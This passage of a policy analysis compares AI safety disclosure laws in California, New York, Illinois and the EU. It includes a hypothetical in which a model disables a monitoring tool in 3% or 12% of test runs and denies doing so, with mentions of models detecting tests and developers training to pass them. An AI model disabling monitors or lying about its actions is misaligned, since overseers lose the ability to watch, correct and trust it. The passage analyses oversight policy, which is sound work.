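The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the two California laws because it feared that every state would set its own standards. Developers already have to report an incident within 15 days in California, and will soon have to do so within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Companies must also pay people to write the reports, which takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A compliance team costing $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but about 0.01% at one that earns $40 billion.

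Legislators drafted the laws in ways that answer much of this objection. New York copied most of California's text, and both states let a developer meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. The revenue threshold spares smaller firms most of the work, but a new company with rich investors and few sales could train a very capable model without having to publish a framework. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

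The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against compulsory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that people mostly don't read consent forms, loan documents and terms of service, often don't understand them and rarely make better decisions because of them. Legislators keep adding requirements anyway, because disclosures cost the government little. Some of SB 53's requirements are open to this criticism. A release report must include the developer's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports, none of which helps anyone judge how dangerous the model is.

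The objection is weaker for safety frameworks than for loan documents, because SB 53 can work without chatbot customers reading anything. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, read OpenAI's documents and found the missing risk tiers, and a national magazine reported the finding. A developer can still satisfy such readers by completing every required entry. If OpenAI had printed "tier 1" beside loss of control without doing serious work, the Midas Project would have had no omission to report. Only someone who could examine the evidence behind the rating would have noticed the problem. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from transparency to verification.

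Critics also worry that criminals will read what developers publish. SB 53 lets developers remove details that would threaten public safety or their own security, and it withholds incident reports and internal risk summaries from the public. The legislature's reason was that releasing these documents could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a method of disabling a monitoring system, but the law also withholds the fact that a company's internal model disabled one. The office could publish a short account of each serious report that names the company and omits the method, but it would need new powers to do so.

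### One bad result under four designs

Suppose a developer's staff already use its new model. In a test designed to tempt the model, it switches off a monitoring tool in 30 of 1,000 runs and denies having done so. In a second, harder test, it does the same in 120 of 1,000. The developer would prefer not to disclose either result.

If the law makes developers publish their findings, the public learns about the 3% and can ask what the company intends to do. The public would also learn about the 12% if the law covered every test, but might not if it covered only the tests in the developer's framework. Even with both figures, readers can't compare the model with rivals that took different tests. They may also have to wait until the model goes on sale to see any figure.

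Confidential reporting gets the result to officials sooner, and the developer has less to lose by being frank. Officials can also ask whether it ran any other tests, but the public learns almost nothing. If five developers report and officials announce that one of them had a serious result, outsiders who know nothing else will give each developer a 20% chance of being the one. They also can't treat a company's silence as a bad sign, because careful companies are just as silent.

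If a regulator requires a standard test, outsiders can compare developers. Suppose this model disables its monitor in 3% of runs, and four rivals' models do so in 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 1%. A customer can see which model is worst. Everyone also knows that the test took place. But developers know what the test will be and can train a model until it passes. The developer's 12% result on its own harder test would stay private, and so would any danger the regulator hadn't thought of.

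An outside examiner can ask for every test the developer has run, and so find the 12%. The examiner can also read the logs to see whether the model suspected it was being tested. How much the public learns depends on what the examiner may publish. An examiner with broad rights to publish could report both rates and explain that it had removed the method. If those rights were narrow, it might say only that it had serious concerns about monitoring, and outsiders would know there was a problem but not how large it was.

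| Design | What the public learns | What officials learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish findings | 3%, and perhaps 12%, possibly not until release | The same as the public | Tests outside the rule |
| Report confidentially | At most that some developer had a serious result | 3%, and 12% if they ask | From the public, nearly everything |
| Compel a standard test | 3%, next to rivals' rates | The same as the public | The harder test, and dangers the regulator missed |
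| Admit outside examiners | The examiner's conclusions, and both rates if it may publish them | Whatever the examiner may pass on | Evidence the company can make the examiner remove |

These designs work better together. An examiner could confirm that the developer ran the standard test on the real model rather than a version trained to pass it. The standard test would give readers a figure to compare even if the developer cut most of the examiner's report. California's SB 53 combines publication with confidential reporting. If this developer treated the tests as assessments of catastrophic risk, it would send officials a summary within about three months and publish one when it released the model. The EU combines confidential reporting with compulsory testing, though developers still choose many of the tests. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check whether the developer had followed its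 own framework. But if the developer had not committed to the harder test in that framework, leaving out the 12% might not break any rule.
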